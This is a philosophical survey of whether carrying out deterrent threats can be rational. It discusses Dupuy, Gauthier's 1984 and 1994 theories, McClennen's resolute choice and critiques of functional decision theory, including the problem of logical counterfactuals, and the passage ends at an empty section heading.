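Kavka and Lewis assume that a sincere threat can deter. Dupuy (2021), in *On the Rationality and Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks this assumption needs an argument. Criminal justice deters partly because it sometimes fails, since people then see offenders punished and learn the penalty for a crime. People cannot learn from failures of nuclear deterrence in this way, because even one failure would be too many. Inference's *Mad Made World* adds that a state under attack either was bluffing and will not retaliate, or was sincere and failed to deter the attack. But a threat that fails today may have worked for years, so this objection is weaker than it sounds.

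Dupuy's main argument is about time. People usually picture the future as branching, where an attack prevented by a threat lies on a branch not taken. In *The War That Must Not Occur*, Dupuy proposes a different picture for catastrophes, which he calls "projected time", in which there is a single future, fixed but not yet determinate, and any possible catastrophe is bound to occur. According to the summary of a later chapter, the paradoxes of deterrence arise only on the branching picture.

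According to *Mad Made World*, a fixed future must not cause people to act in ways that prevent it. If the fixed future contains an attack followed by retaliation, an attacker who foresees this will hold back, so neither event happens and that was not the future after all. If it contains no retaliation, the attacker has nothing to fear. A fixed future therefore cannot include a threat that is certain to succeed. On this view, deterrence can work only if the future somehow includes both escalation and its absence, and the adversaries remain uncertain which will happen.

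Lewis had written elsewhere that "it is our military capacities that matter, not our intentions", and Dupuy agrees that deterrence can be effective only through the mere existence of the weapons. But if whatever is possible must happen, Dupuy argues, being able to kill a billion people is no different from having killed them. This removes the gap between intending and acting on which Kavka and Lewis relied, and Dupuy concludes that having the weapons is an abomination.

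All this depends on the premise that what never happens was never possible, which there is little reason to accept. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Likewise, it can be true that a defender would retaliate if attacked even if nobody ever attacks her, and an attacker can predict this without foreseeing any actual retaliation. The equilibrium with the threat in the simple game is an example. Dupuy's point about missing evidence does not depend on the premise. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 does not show how well the threats worked, and Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, attributed that absence to luck.

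## Gauthier and McClennen on keeping to a plan

Kavka and Lewis treat forming a deterrent intention and acting on it as two separate acts, so that the first can be right and the second wrong. David Gauthier rejected this separation in 1984, arguing that if it is rational for a defender to adopt a plan, it is also rational for her to carry it out, even when choosing afresh would lead her to do something else. In 1994 he decided he had gone too far and withdrew his defence of retaliation. Edward McClennen defended a similar view of plans in general, which he called resolute choice.

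### From the intention to the act

MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs Gauthier's argument. A sincere intention to retaliate makes an attack less likely, so forming one can have a higher expected utility than any alternative. When it does, forming the intention is rational. But nobody can rationally intend an act that she thinks irrational, so retaliating must be rational too. It remains rational after the attack, as long as nothing has happened that the defender didn't allow for when she formed the intention. Kavka starts from the same premise about intentions but concludes that a rational defender cannot intend to retaliate.

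Finkelstein (1999), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, gives Gauthier's condition for a rational threat. Let a be the probability of an attack if the defender sincerely threatens to retaliate, and b the probability if she doesn't. The threat is rational if

[a × U(attack, retaliate) + (1 − a) × U(no attack)] − [b × U(attack, yield) + (1 − b) × U(no attack)] > 0

With the payoffs of the simple deterrence game (0 for no attack, −50 for yielding and −60 for retaliating), the condition becomes 50b > 60a, so the threat has to cut the probability of an attack by more than a sixth. If the attacker's forecasts are 90% accurate, a is 0.1 and b is 0.9, so the threat cuts the probability by eight-ninths. Even if retaliating left her with −5,000, a threat that cut the probability by more than 99% would still meet the condition.

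A causal theorist could use the same calculation to decide whether to buy a machine that retaliates. The disputed step is from intending to retaliate to retaliating. The game theorists Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour thought that Gauthier's calculation made sense only if a precommitment guaranteed the retaliation. MacIntosh remarks that the argument sounds like a non sequitur, because its premise is that something would be advantageous if it were true and its conclusion is that it is true.

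Gauthier argues that a rational agent need not pick the best act every time. She can instead pick the disposition that is best to have and then act on it. If she is disposed to retaliate, attackers will more often leave her alone. If she does retaliate, he says, her act is rational because it expresses a disposition she was right to adopt. He used a parallel argument about morality in *Morals by Agreement*. As MacIntosh outlines it in *Two Gauthiers?*, a disposition to behave morally towards people who are similarly disposed brings the highest utility one can practically attain in dealing with them, so it is rational to behave morally towards them.

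Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, sided with Gauthier about what is permissible as well as what is rational, holding that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification. An example from Larry Alexander, which Finkelstein repeats, shows why such a principle needs limits. Alexander inferred a right to harm wrongdoers from the right to threaten them. On his account, a town could set a machine gun to fire on people who trespass on the courthouse lawn, provided it gave them enough warning.

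Mark Vorobej, who set out the paradox in *Gauthier on Deterrence* (1986), objected that the defender's best disposition changes when the attack comes, from being disposed to retaliate to being disposed not to. If her acts should express the best disposition, she should yield once attacked, and because she can foresee this, she cannot rationally intend to retaliate beforehand.

Gauthier had anticipated this. He thought the defender had already counted the cost of a failed threat when she chose her disposition, so considering it again after an attack would count it twice. He also thought that someone who recalculates after an attack would never have deterred anyone. MacIntosh still thinks Vorobej is right, because after the attack the defender's disposition can no longer deter it, and she no longer gains anything from being a person who doesn't recalculate. Gauthier also suggested that she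 might act on her earlier decision without deliberating again. But if she is unable to reopen the question, she has in effect turned herself into the machine, and her retaliation is closer to a reflex than to a choice.

### Resolute choice

McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) concerns choices spread over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) says that someone has a dynamic choice problem when a series of choices serves her concerns badly, even though each choice seems to serve them well.

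Suppose a woman wants to watch one episode of a series and then sleep. She values this at 5, going straight to bed at 0, and staying up all night at −10. She knows that after each episode she will want to see another. A myopic chooser ignores these later preferences, so she starts one episode and ends up watching all night. A sophisticated chooser plans around them, so she either goes straight to bed or pays up to 5 for a timer that switches off the television. A resolute chooser watches one episode and goes to bed because that was her plan.

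McClennen took the distinction between myopic and sophisticated choice from an article by the economist Robert Strotz. He accepted that a sophisticated chooser can avoid much of the harm that a myopic one suffers. For example, she will see through a money pump, a series of trades that each look attractive but together leave her poorer. But he objected that she still gets less than she could. McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, extends this objection to groups. People can gain by living under shared rules that really constrain them, but on the standard theory they can treat a rule only as a maxim, so they have to settle for a second-best outcome.

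A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) is a sophisticated chooser. She buys the retaliating machine if she can and otherwise yields. A resolute defender doesn't need the machine, and a resolute hitchhiker pays the driver.

It is less clear what the resolute chooser wants when the first episode ends. If she still wants to watch another, she needs a reason to act against that desire, and having made a plan may not seem enough. If making the plan has changed what she wants, she has no conflict to resolve, but then she is just a person whose desires happen to follow her plans. McClennen's account can be read either way. It requires a new theory of rational choice on the first reading and mostly an unusual psychology on the second.

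### Better off than with no plan

Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) begins with a story adapted from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week, and his neighbour's a week after that. Each would do better if they harvested together. She will help him if she expects him to help her in return, but he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, and he doesn't care about her. He is also a poor liar. If he chooses each act by its consequences, he will not return her help. She knows this, so each harvests alone.

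One response is that the farmer should convince himself, falsely, that returning the help is rational. Gauthier thinks this response depends on a bad comparison with belief. A useful belief can still be false, because truth doesn't depend on how anyone reasons, but he denies that single acts have a similar independent standard of rationality. On his view, an act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it, and a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go as well as possible. The effects of using it include the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance.

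Gauthier therefore thinks that you should drink the toxin in Kavka's puzzle. You would agree to spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a timer set to release the toxin in the morning, if the billionaire would accept that as proof of your intention. Making up your mind to drink would earn the same money without the uncomfortable night, and he thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". But the couch example shows only that having no choice in the morning would be worth an uncomfortable night, not what you should do if you still have a choice.

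Michael Bratman, who disagrees with Gauthier about the toxin, takes a middle view. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argues that people with limited time and attention need fairly stable plans to coordinate their actions over time and with other people. Reconsidering every plan would defeat this purpose, so it is rational to leave most plans alone. But the general usefulness of stable plans is not a reason to follow one whatever the consequences. In later work, he asked whether the agent would come to regret abandoning the plan. The woman who stays up all night will regret it in the morning. Someone who has been paid and doesn't drink the toxin has nothing to regret, and the same seems true of a hitchhiker who keeps his money. Bratman's view therefore supports keeping resolutions against temptation, but not carrying out threats.

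Gauthier doesn't think people should keep every commitment either. If a man promises to meet someone tomorrow, come what may, but has forgotten that he must prepare for an important interview, he should break his promise. Gauthier considers releasing people from any commitment that it was irrational to make, but finds this too lenient. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for something the owner would have sold for $50. The buyer should have offered less, but if he thought this excused him from paying, it would be unwise to sell to him.

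On Gauthier's solution, when the time comes to act, the agent compares how well she expects her life to go if she carries out her commitment with how well she would have expected it to go if she had never made one. She should carry it out only if the first is better. The buyer still gains by paying $100, provided the object is worth that much to him, so he should pay. The man with the interview would have done better to promise nothing, so he should not keep his promise.

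The test gives different results for different cases that involve a forecaster. The table below assumes that the forecaster is nearly always right, and that an agent without the plan would have got what such agents usually get. It counts a day's illness from the toxin as a $100,000 loss.

| When the agent has to act | Result of carrying out the plan | Result of never having had it | What the 1994 test favours |
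|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin puzzle, money already paid | 900,000 | 0 | drink |
| Hitchhiker, safely in town | 999,000 | 0 | pay |
| Transparent boxes, million in view | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | leave the thousand |
| Transparent boxes, no million | 0 | 1,000 | take the thousand |
| Defender, after an attack | −60 | −50 | yield |

Under the 1984 theory, the agent carries out the plan in all five cases, as long as it was the best one to adopt. Under the 1994 test, she carries it out only when it has worked. Gauthier saw that a threat would normally fail this test, because making one means committing yourself to an act that leaves you worse off than giving in. He therefore accepted that his defence of deterrence was mistaken.

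His reason is that when a threat fails, the defender learns that making it did her no good, though she had thought it was her best course. The hitchhiker learns nothing similar, because his plan got him the ride he wanted. But if the defender knows she will have no reason to carry out a threat, she cannot sincerely make it, so an attacker who can read her intentions isn't deterred. If his forecasts are 90% accurate, her expected payoff falls from −6 to −45.

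### Promises that go wrong

The test also rules out some promises. In one of Gauthier's examples, the farmer gets 5 if he harvests alone. If he and his neighbour help each other, he gets 8 with a probability of 0.8 and 0 with a probability of 0.2, depending on luck. Promising to help her whatever happens is worth 6.4 to him. She would get 10 from that promise, rather than the 9 she gets if she doesn't help him, so both of them want the deal. But if his luck is bad, keeping the promise will leave him with 0 when he could have had 5, so under the test he would break it. The only promise he can sincerely make is to help her if his luck is good. That is worth only 8 to her, so she refuses, and he is left with 5.

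Finkelstein uses a similar case to argue that Gauthier should not have separated threats from assurances. Clarence's field is twice as large as Doreen's, so she offers him only a 50% chance of help with his ploughing if he commits to helping with hers. He agrees, they toss a coin, and he loses. It seems he should still plough her field, because he received the fair chance he had bargained for. Finkelstein thinks a defender whose threat fails is in the same position, because she received the lower chance of being attacked that she wanted.

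Finkelstein supports the idea that a chance is itself a benefit by pointing to courts that have awarded damages to patients who lost a chance of recovery through negligence. On her account, it is rational to carry out a failed threat if

(b − a) × value of preventing the attack > cost of retaliating

The right-hand side is the full cost of carrying out the threat, because the defender now has to carry it out. Gauthier's 1984 condition multiplied that cost by the probability that she would have to. Finkelstein illustrates the difference with Abigail, who wants to stop Burt, with whom she is having an affair, from applying for a job. She threatens to tell his wife about the affair. Keeping him from applying is worth $1,000 to her, and telling his wife would cost her $300. The threat lowers the probability that he will apply from 0.8 to 0.6, a benefit of 0.2 × 1,000 = $200. The expected cost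 is 0.6 × 300 = $180, so the threat passes the 1984 condition. It fails Finkelstein's, because $200 is less than the full cost of $300.

In the simple deterrence game, preventing the attack is worth 50 to the defender and retaliating loses her 10. With forecasts that are 90% accurate, the benefit is 0.8 × 50 = 40, which exceeds the loss, so on Finkelstein's account she should retaliate even after deterrence has failed. The same holds whenever the accuracy exceeds 0.6, compared with 6/11 under the 1984 condition. Finkelstein's threshold is higher, and matches that of the corresponding Newcomb problem, because the defender treats the loss of 10 as certain.

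The argument depends on the claim that a past chance still counts after it has come to nothing. Someone who buys a losing lottery ticket may have made a good bet, but she has gained nothing from it. Finkelstein acknowledges that her parallel might lead some readers to reject Gauthier's view of assurances too, and this seems to be the parallel's most troubling implication for Gauthier. The hitchhiker got his ride and the defender didn't get her peace, but neither can now affect whether the plan worked. If that releases the defender, Gauthier needs to explain why it doesn't release the hitchhiker.

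Gauthier tried to recover some threats by applying his test to whole policies. A firm might lose money by retaliating against a rival's price cut and still be better off than if it had never had a policy of retaliating. Suppose that in Selten's chain store game, a policy of fighting every entrant has kept competitors out of nineteen towns, and a competitor enters the twentieth. If the store fights, its total payoff is 19 × 5 + 0 = 95, compared with 40 if it had never had the policy. By Gauthier's test it should therefore fight, although it has nobody left to deter.

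A policy cannot justify what Gauthier calls apocalyptic threats, because carrying them out would bring utter disaster on the person who made them, and no earlier gains could outweigh that. All-out nuclear retaliation is an example if it would also destroy the retaliating country. The policy is also hard to justify in the first town, where it hasn't yet brought any gains. If a competitor enters there, the store has to start a price war in the hope of benefits that may never come. Joe Mintoff raised this second objection in an unpublished paper, and according to Finkelstein, Gauthier came to accept it.

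### MacIntosh's objections

MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, judges both of Gauthier's theories by Gauthier's own standard, that the right way to deliberate is the one that makes one's life go best. By that standard, the 1994 test looks worse than the theory it replaced, because a defender who cannot threaten avoids a small risk of having to retaliate but accepts a much larger risk of attack. MacIntosh suggests that this defender is minimising the worst possible disaster, whereas under the 1984 theory she would maximise expected utility.

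MacIntosh thinks the test may rest on whether the agent has a consolation. A hitchhiker who pays can tell himself that he is still better off than if he had never planned to pay, while a defender who retaliates has no similar consolation. But both could do better at that moment by abandoning the plan, so MacIntosh sees only a difference of degree between them.

The test does rest on a recognisable principle, that a commitment should bind you only if you are better off for having made it. The test also releases the farmer from a risky promise that many people would think he should keep, so Gauthier did not simply fit it to intuitions about deterrence. But the principle is hard to derive from his standard. His argument from new knowledge doesn't help, because the defender may have judged the odds correctly and still been attacked. She knew that the threat might fail and may even have expected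 it to. Gauthier replies that no way of deliberating can look best from every point in time. If the defender had to carry out a disastrous threat merely because it once had good prospects, she would be knowingly defeating her own aim. That is a good reason not to return to the 1984 theory, but it also applies, on a much smaller scale, to the hitchhiker's thousand dollars.

Both theories may also fail to get the farmer to keep his word. Once his neighbour has helped him, the way of deliberating that would make the rest of his life go best is one that lets him leave for Florida. MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem. It is Vorobej's objection applied to assurances. Gauthier replied to MacIntosh in correspondence that a person who would revert in this way never had the most advantageous way of deliberating. MacIntosh agrees, but he doesn't think Gauthier has described a way of deliberating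 that avoids the problem. The farmer still has his original desires, which still count against helping.

MacIntosh also charges that nobody could follow the 1994 theory in a deterrence case. The defender might be able to have herself brainwashed into wanting to retaliate. He argues that the theory requires this, because it would make her life go better, and also forbids it, because it would give her an intention that the theory counts as irrational. He brings the same charge against orthodox theory and the 1984 version. The charge seems too strong, because a theory can forbid someone to form an intention by deliberating while allowing her to do something else that will cause her to have it. Kavka made this distinction when he argued that a good person might have to corrupt herself.

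MacIntosh himself proposes that the agent revise her aims. The farmer should come to care more about keeping promises than about what he originally wanted. The defender should acquire a desire to retaliate if the attacker strikes. Retaliating will then serve the desires she has when she acts, so she can sincerely intend it beforehand and has no reason to revert afterwards. Many philosophers would call this bad faith, but MacIntosh argues that their view leads to contradictions.

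If people can change their desires in this way, the proposal solves the reversion problem. But it also abandons what was distinctive about Gauthier's view, since the agent once again does whatever best serves her present desires. A follower of CDT could endorse the change for the same reason she would buy a retaliating machine. Unlike buying the machine, though, changing her desires would require the defender to give up her original priority of minimizing harm, because by the time of the attack she would want revenge more.

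## Functional decision theory and choosing as an algorithm

MacIntosh wanted the defender to change her desires so that retaliating would serve them. Under functional decision theory (FDT), she keeps her desires and needs no vow or machine beforehand. She can first consider the problem after the attack and still calculate that she should retaliate. The calculation favours retaliation because she takes herself to be choosing the output of her decision algorithm.

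### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with arithmetic. Suppose two people each type 6288 + 1048 into a calculator. If one display shows 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other does too, because both calculators compute the same sum, even though neither affects the other and their designs may differ. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence, meaning that if the sum came out differently, both displays would too.

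A forecaster who works out what you will do resembles the second calculator. He has some model of how you decide, and unless he has made a mistake, its answer matches yours. Your choice and his forecast then depend on the same computation. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) asks what would happen if she acted differently while the forecast stayed the same. A follower of FDT asks what would happen if the computation had a different output, which would change the forecast too. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) describes her as choosing the output with the best effects "across all instances of that algorithm".

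Many correlations do not come from a shared computation. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. Yudkowsky and Soares also count the gene that causes both smoking and cancer as a mere correlate, because it does not compute the smoker's decision. A follower of FDT therefore smokes, as a follower of CDT would, but takes one box, as a follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) would.

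Gibbard and Harper had argued that no rational agent could consistently do both. Yudkowsky's answer was to imagine offering a follower of CDT two binding commitments in advance, one to take a single box and one to give up smoking. She would jump at the first and turn down the second, so even by her own lights the two cases differ in some way that matters. (Yudkowsky and Soares nonetheless advise philosophers to abandon the smoking case. If everybody in it followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and the correlation that is supposed to worry them would disappear.)

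FDT grew out of two earlier proposals. In Wei Dai's updateless decision theory of 2009, the agent picks the response to each possible observation that looks best under her initial probabilities, which she does not revise when she observes something. In Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory of 2010, she chooses as if she were determining the output of the abstract computation she carries out. Levinstein and Soares describe FDT as a generalization of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's, developed largely in unpublished discussions.

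### The formula

Yudkowsky and Soares state the rule as follows, with small changes of notation:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E( V | do( F(P, G, x) = a ) )

Here *a* is an act open to the agent, and "argmax" picks the act that makes the rest of the expression largest. V is the utility of the outcome, and E is its expected value. P contains the agent's probabilities, and x is what she has observed. G is a graph, a diagram whose arrows show which facts would change if others did. All the arrows in CDT's graph stand for causes, but some in FDT's stand for logical or mathematical dependence, so an arrow can run from a computation to somebody's forecast of it.

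F(P, G, x) is the variable in the agent's model that stands for the output of her own decision procedure, given the same probabilities P, graph G and observations x. The procedure therefore refers to itself. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this is not a problem, because she needs only a variable for the output and does not have to know its value in advance. Stephen Kleene's 1938 theorem shows how to build programs that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

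The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It tells the agent to set F to a, follow the arrows leading out of F, recalculate everything they reach, and leave the rest alone. The corresponding rule for CDT is

CDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E( V | do( Act = a ), Obs = x )

This sets the physical act, not the output of the procedure. Like EDT's rule, it also contains the term "Obs = x", which means the agent first revises her probabilities to fit what she has seen. In FDT's rule, x appears only inside F, so the agent uses what she has seen to identify which output she is choosing, but not to revise the probabilities she uses to choose it. For threats, this second difference matters more than the first, because a defender who has been attacked knows what the attacker did.

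### Three cases

In Newcomb's problem with a forecaster of accuracy 0.99, a follower of FDT sets the output to "one box" and follows the arrows. Her hand takes one box, the forecaster has expected this with a probability of 0.99, and the box is full with that probability. Then she sets the output to "two boxes" and does the same. The results are

output "one box": 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000

output "two boxes": 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

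These figures are the same as EDT's, but FDT calculates them differently. Under FDT, she should still take one box even after she has seen that she will do so and is almost certain that the million is there. To imagine taking both, she has to imagine that her procedure outputs "two boxes", and in that case the forecaster would probably not have put the million there.

An FDT agent also rejects the argument from dominance, which holds the predictor's forecast fixed while the agent's act varies. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 while 6288 + 1048 still equals 7336. They add that each way of constructing hypotheticals has its own notion of dominance, so dominance cannot settle which way is right. That seems correct, though it also means FDT's version of dominance is no evidence for FDT.

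The hitchhiker is now in town, and the driver had a 0.9 probability of predicting him correctly. He is choosing what his decision procedure outputs when he is in town. If it outputs "pay", the driver will probably have foreseen that and picked him up. If it outputs "don't pay", the driver will probably have left him behind. He does not update these probabilities on having been rescued, so he compares the same expected values he could have worked out in the desert, $899,100 for paying and $100,000 for not paying, and he pays. He therefore doesn't need to have bound himself beforehand. McClennen's resolute chooser has to explain why she keeps to a plan that she would abandon if she chose afresh, but a follower of FDT who chose afresh would choose the same plan.

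The defender reasons in the same way after an attack. If her procedure outputs "retaliate", the attacker will probably have foreseen that and held back, whereas if it outputs "yield", he will probably have attacked. With forecasts that are 90% accurate, "retaliate" is worth −6 to her and "yield" −45, the same as the two plans before the attack. She therefore retaliates, knowing that she will get −60 when yielding would have given her −50. Her reason for retaliating rests on a hypothetical in which she most likely sees no attack. Yudkowsky and Soares openly accept this oddity and apply the same reasoning to a victim of blackmail. They hold that an agent should allow that she might have observed something else if her procedure had a different output.

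Neal's simulation argument also supports retaliation, but only if the defender thinks she might be a conscious simulation inside the attacker's forecast. Under FDT, she should retaliate even if she is certain that she is the real defender, as long as the forecast came from the same computation as her choice.

Under FDT she is not vengeful in general. If she knows that this attacker strikes everyone regardless of forecasts, no arrow runs from her procedure to the attack, and she yields. Matters become stranger when she cannot tell what sort of attacker she faces. Let k be her probability, before any attack, that he ignores forecasts. Then

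output "retaliate": −60k − 6(1 − k) = −6 − 54k

output "yield": −50k − 45(1 − k) = −45 − 5k

Retaliating does better whenever k is below 39/49, or about 0.8. Suppose k is 0.5. If she is going to retaliate and an attack comes anyway, the probability that the attacker ignores forecasts is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. Under FDT, she should still retaliate, even though she now believes that nothing could have deterred this attacker, probably, because FDT evaluates her choice using the original 0.5 instead of the updated 91%. People who find this absurd are objecting to the missing "Obs = x". They could put that term back and still accept everything about the two calculators.

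The formula above chooses one act at a time. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses a whole plan, which maps observations to acts, and say that the difference matters only in some problems with several agents. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes one such problem. A thousand identical agents each learn their own number, from 1 to 1,000. Any of them can pay $1 to volunteer, and if at least one does, everyone who didn't gets $1 million.

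loops believes that the version that chooses acts would treat agents with different numbers as independent, so nobody would volunteer. Under the other version, a plan such as "number 1 volunteers and nobody else does" is worth about $999,000 to someone who hasn't yet learned her number. But there are a thousand equally good plans of this kind, and the paper contains no rule for choosing among them. If they do all settle on that plan, agent number 1 pays her dollar and gets nothing, much like a defender whose threat has failed.

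### One precommitment for everything

Yudkowsky and Soares write that followers of FDT "simply act as they would have ideally precommitted to act". A causal theorist may wonder whether FDT then adds anything new. A follower of CDT might consider making a single vow early in life to do whatever the best plan requires in every situation she meets. If she can bind herself to the vow, it will influence later predictions of her behavior, so CDT recommends it. Afterwards she takes one box, pays drivers and retaliates. Someone who met her only then might be unable to tell her from a follower of FDT.

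FDT can be read as a theory of commitment, as the title *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests. (LessWrong is the online forum where people worked out much of this theory.) This reading makes some of FDT's harsher verdicts easier to understand, because a commitment worth making can still turn out terribly on rare occasions. In MacAskill's Bomb case, for example, under FDT a person should take a box that visibly contains a live bomb. The reading also avoids any puzzle about computations, since a commitment affects later forecasts through ordinary causes.

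The reading suits people who think a theory of choice should assess choices and leave the value of dispositions to another subject. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* quotes a critic of FDT who makes this distinction, and replies that he is winning the argument by definition. The reply is fair if the critic's definition is his only argument. But Kavka and Lewis gave reasons that do not depend on how anyone defines decision theory for separating the value of an intention from the value of the act.

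A correspondent whose comments MIRI published offers a friendlier version of the proposal, in which people misdescribe problems that contain very good forecasters but their decision theories are not wrong. The correspondent thinks standard methods give the right answer once the problem is described as a choice among an algorithm's outputs. This version differs from the original mostly in wording, though a causal theorist who takes both boxes would deny having misdescribed the problem.

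Defenders of FDT reply in part that precommitting takes foresight and may cost money, and that an agent who has never heard of forecasters will not have done it. A follower of FDT can work out what to do when the problem arrives. This practical advantage counts in favour of FDT as advice, but it doesn't show that FDT differs in principle from a very thorough precommitment.

A better answer is that the vow CDT recommends is not fully general. Like the decision rule rewritten on Monday, it exempts anyone whose forecast rests on information from before it was made. If such a rival has studied the defender's reasoning closely enough to be right 90% of the time, a defender who follows CDT can expect −45 from dealing with him, whereas one who follows FDT can expect −6. In the extreme case, Meacham's forecaster makes the prediction before the agent is born, so no vow the agent makes could come early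 enough.

CDT and FDT also disagree about exact copies, such as Carlsmith's identical programs. Yudkowsky and Soares put twins who reason identically in the same position. Each twin can cooperate by giving up $1,000. Under CDT, neither has any reason to vow beforehand to do so, since the vow would lose her the money whatever the other twin did and would not affect the other twin. Under FDT, both cooperate.

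FDT's defenders are right that it is not just CDT with one precommitment added. Someone could try to save the commitment reading by saying that the agent should act as if she had made her vow before every forecast, including those made before her birth. But nobody made such a vow, and CDT does not recommend making it now. "Act as if you had" is therefore a rule of choice in its own right, and it gives the same verdicts as FDT in these cases.

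The difference may be small in practice, however. A forecast made before a person's birth, or in her early childhood, could hardly come from a model of how she now reasons. It would rest on her family, her genes or the habits of people like her. By Yudkowsky and Soares's own standard, such a forecast is closer to the pink calculators than to the matching sums, so a follower of FDT should take both boxes. FDT clearly differs from a timely vow only when the forecaster accurately modelled the agent's reasoning before she could bind herself. Neal's forecaster, who sorts people into groups, qualifies only if the people in a group decide by nearly the same procedure. FDT does not specify how similar the procedures must be, and Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that a full statement of the theory needs a notion of similarity between procedures.

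### Supposing that a computation came out differently

Each worked case gave the graph in advance. The agent's procedure had an arrow to the forecast but not to the gene, and the verdicts followed from this. Pearl explained how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody has done this for the other arrows FDT needs, and that it is not clear whether anyone can do it satisfactorily within Pearl's framework. They call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of their theory.

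More data would not be enough to solve this problem. Given the defender's beliefs and the attack, her procedure has exactly one output, just as 6288 + 1048 has exactly one sum. If that output is "retaliate", it could not possibly have been "yield", any more than the sum could have been different. But to compare her options, she has to suppose that it is "yield" and work out what else would then be true. A claim about what would be true if a fixed computation had a different output is called a logical counterfactual. Philosophers use the wider term "counterpossible" for any claim about what would follow from something impossible, and Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, lists the need for a theory of counterpossibles among the main challenges to FDT.

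Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this is FDT's main drawback compared with CDT, but they consider the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because mathematicians do not yet know whether the conjecture is true, while a follower of FDT facing Newcomb's boxes should be nearly certain that her procedure's output is "one box" and must still reason about what would follow if it were "two boxes".

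They also consider having the agent ask what would happen if she used a different decision procedure, which is at least possible. They argue that this does not help, because the forecaster has modelled the procedure she actually uses. She would also have to suppose that his model had changed, which brings back the original problem.

Schwarz published his objections in the 2018 blog post *On Functional Decision Theory* after refereeing the paper for a philosophy journal. He had recommended that the journal accept a resubmission with major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper. Levinstein and Soares later presented the theory in *The Journal of Philosophy*. Schwarz thinks FDT's recommendations are wrong, and he regards the missing account of logical counterfactuals as a separate fault.

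To prove a claim by contradiction, mathematicians suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime, and derive a contradiction from it. In such proofs they accept everything that follows from the supposition, and every claim follows from a contradiction. If the defender falsely supposed in this way that her procedure outputs "yield", it would follow both that the attacker attacks and that he doesn't, so the supposition would be useless for comparing acts. FDT therefore needs a more selective kind of supposition, and Schwarz knows of no good model of one.

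He also doubts that such a supposition would leave the agent with a coherent set of probabilities. She must presumably stay certain of basic arithmetic, or she could not calculate anything. But basic arithmetic entails that her procedure has its actual output, so she would be certain of some premises and reject what they entail, which ordinary probabilities do not allow. This undermines Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that James Joyce's theorem about preferences covers FDT as well as CDT and EDT, because the theorem assumes that suppositions leave the probabilities coherent.

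A further worry is that supposing FDT outputs *yield* in a situation means supposing it for everyone who has ever used the procedure in that situation, and perhaps in related situations as well. Schwarz gives the example of a man deciding whether to have children. He knows that they would make his life miserable, and he has reason to think that his father followed FDT and faced the same choice. If FDT's output were "no children", he might never have existed. Suppose he values a childless life at 100, a miserable one at 90 and never existing at 0. FDT then recommends having children if the chance that he would not have existed exceeds one in ten. A follower of CDT in his place would remain childless and be happier. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* quotes a reply by Heighn, a defender of FDT, that the case is unfair because it leaves followers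 of FDT no way to do better. Fair or not, the case shows that the man's choice under FDT depends on a supposition about his father that he would not normally think relevant.

These objections left room for a future solution. *Operationalizing FDT*, a later post, tries to define the "do" operation for logical facts, using the hitchhiker as its example. In the October essay *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, jessicata (2026) argues that the difficulty is philosophical after all, and defends the stronger view that the problem is not well posed, so FDT "cannot be adequately formalized".

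A mathematical theory such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, can prove every true statement of the form "this program, given this input, halts and returns this output". The essay defines a computational logical counterfactual as a supposition that a program returned something other than what it really returns, or that it halted when it really runs forever. In jessicata's view, FDT needs such counterfactuals, but there are none to be discovered.

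Suppose an attacker writes his own program, B, to predict a defender whose decision procedure is A. Their code differs, but one can prove that A and B always agree, and both in fact return "retaliate". If the defender supposes instead that A returns "yield", she must give up at least one of two theorems: that B returns "retaliate", or that A and B always agree. If she gives up the first, the forecast changes with her choice and she gets FDT's answer. If she gives up the second, the forecast stays the same and she gets CDT's answer. Arithmetic does not determine which theorem she should give up. FDT's supporters want her to keep the agreement between the programs, but causal theorists dispute exactly this, so FDT's supporters need an independent reason for it.

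This does not prove that no such reason exists, but it makes the word "technical" seem optimistic. Wei Dai, whose updateless theory FDT generalizes, had also briefly criticized logical counterfactuals in 2019. jessicata's criticism covers only the formula in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, not the timeless and updateless theories or an evidential theory that conditions on logical facts. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention an evidential version of FDT, but say that they lack a definition of probabilities conditional on a false logical claim.

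### Getting by without logical counterfactuals

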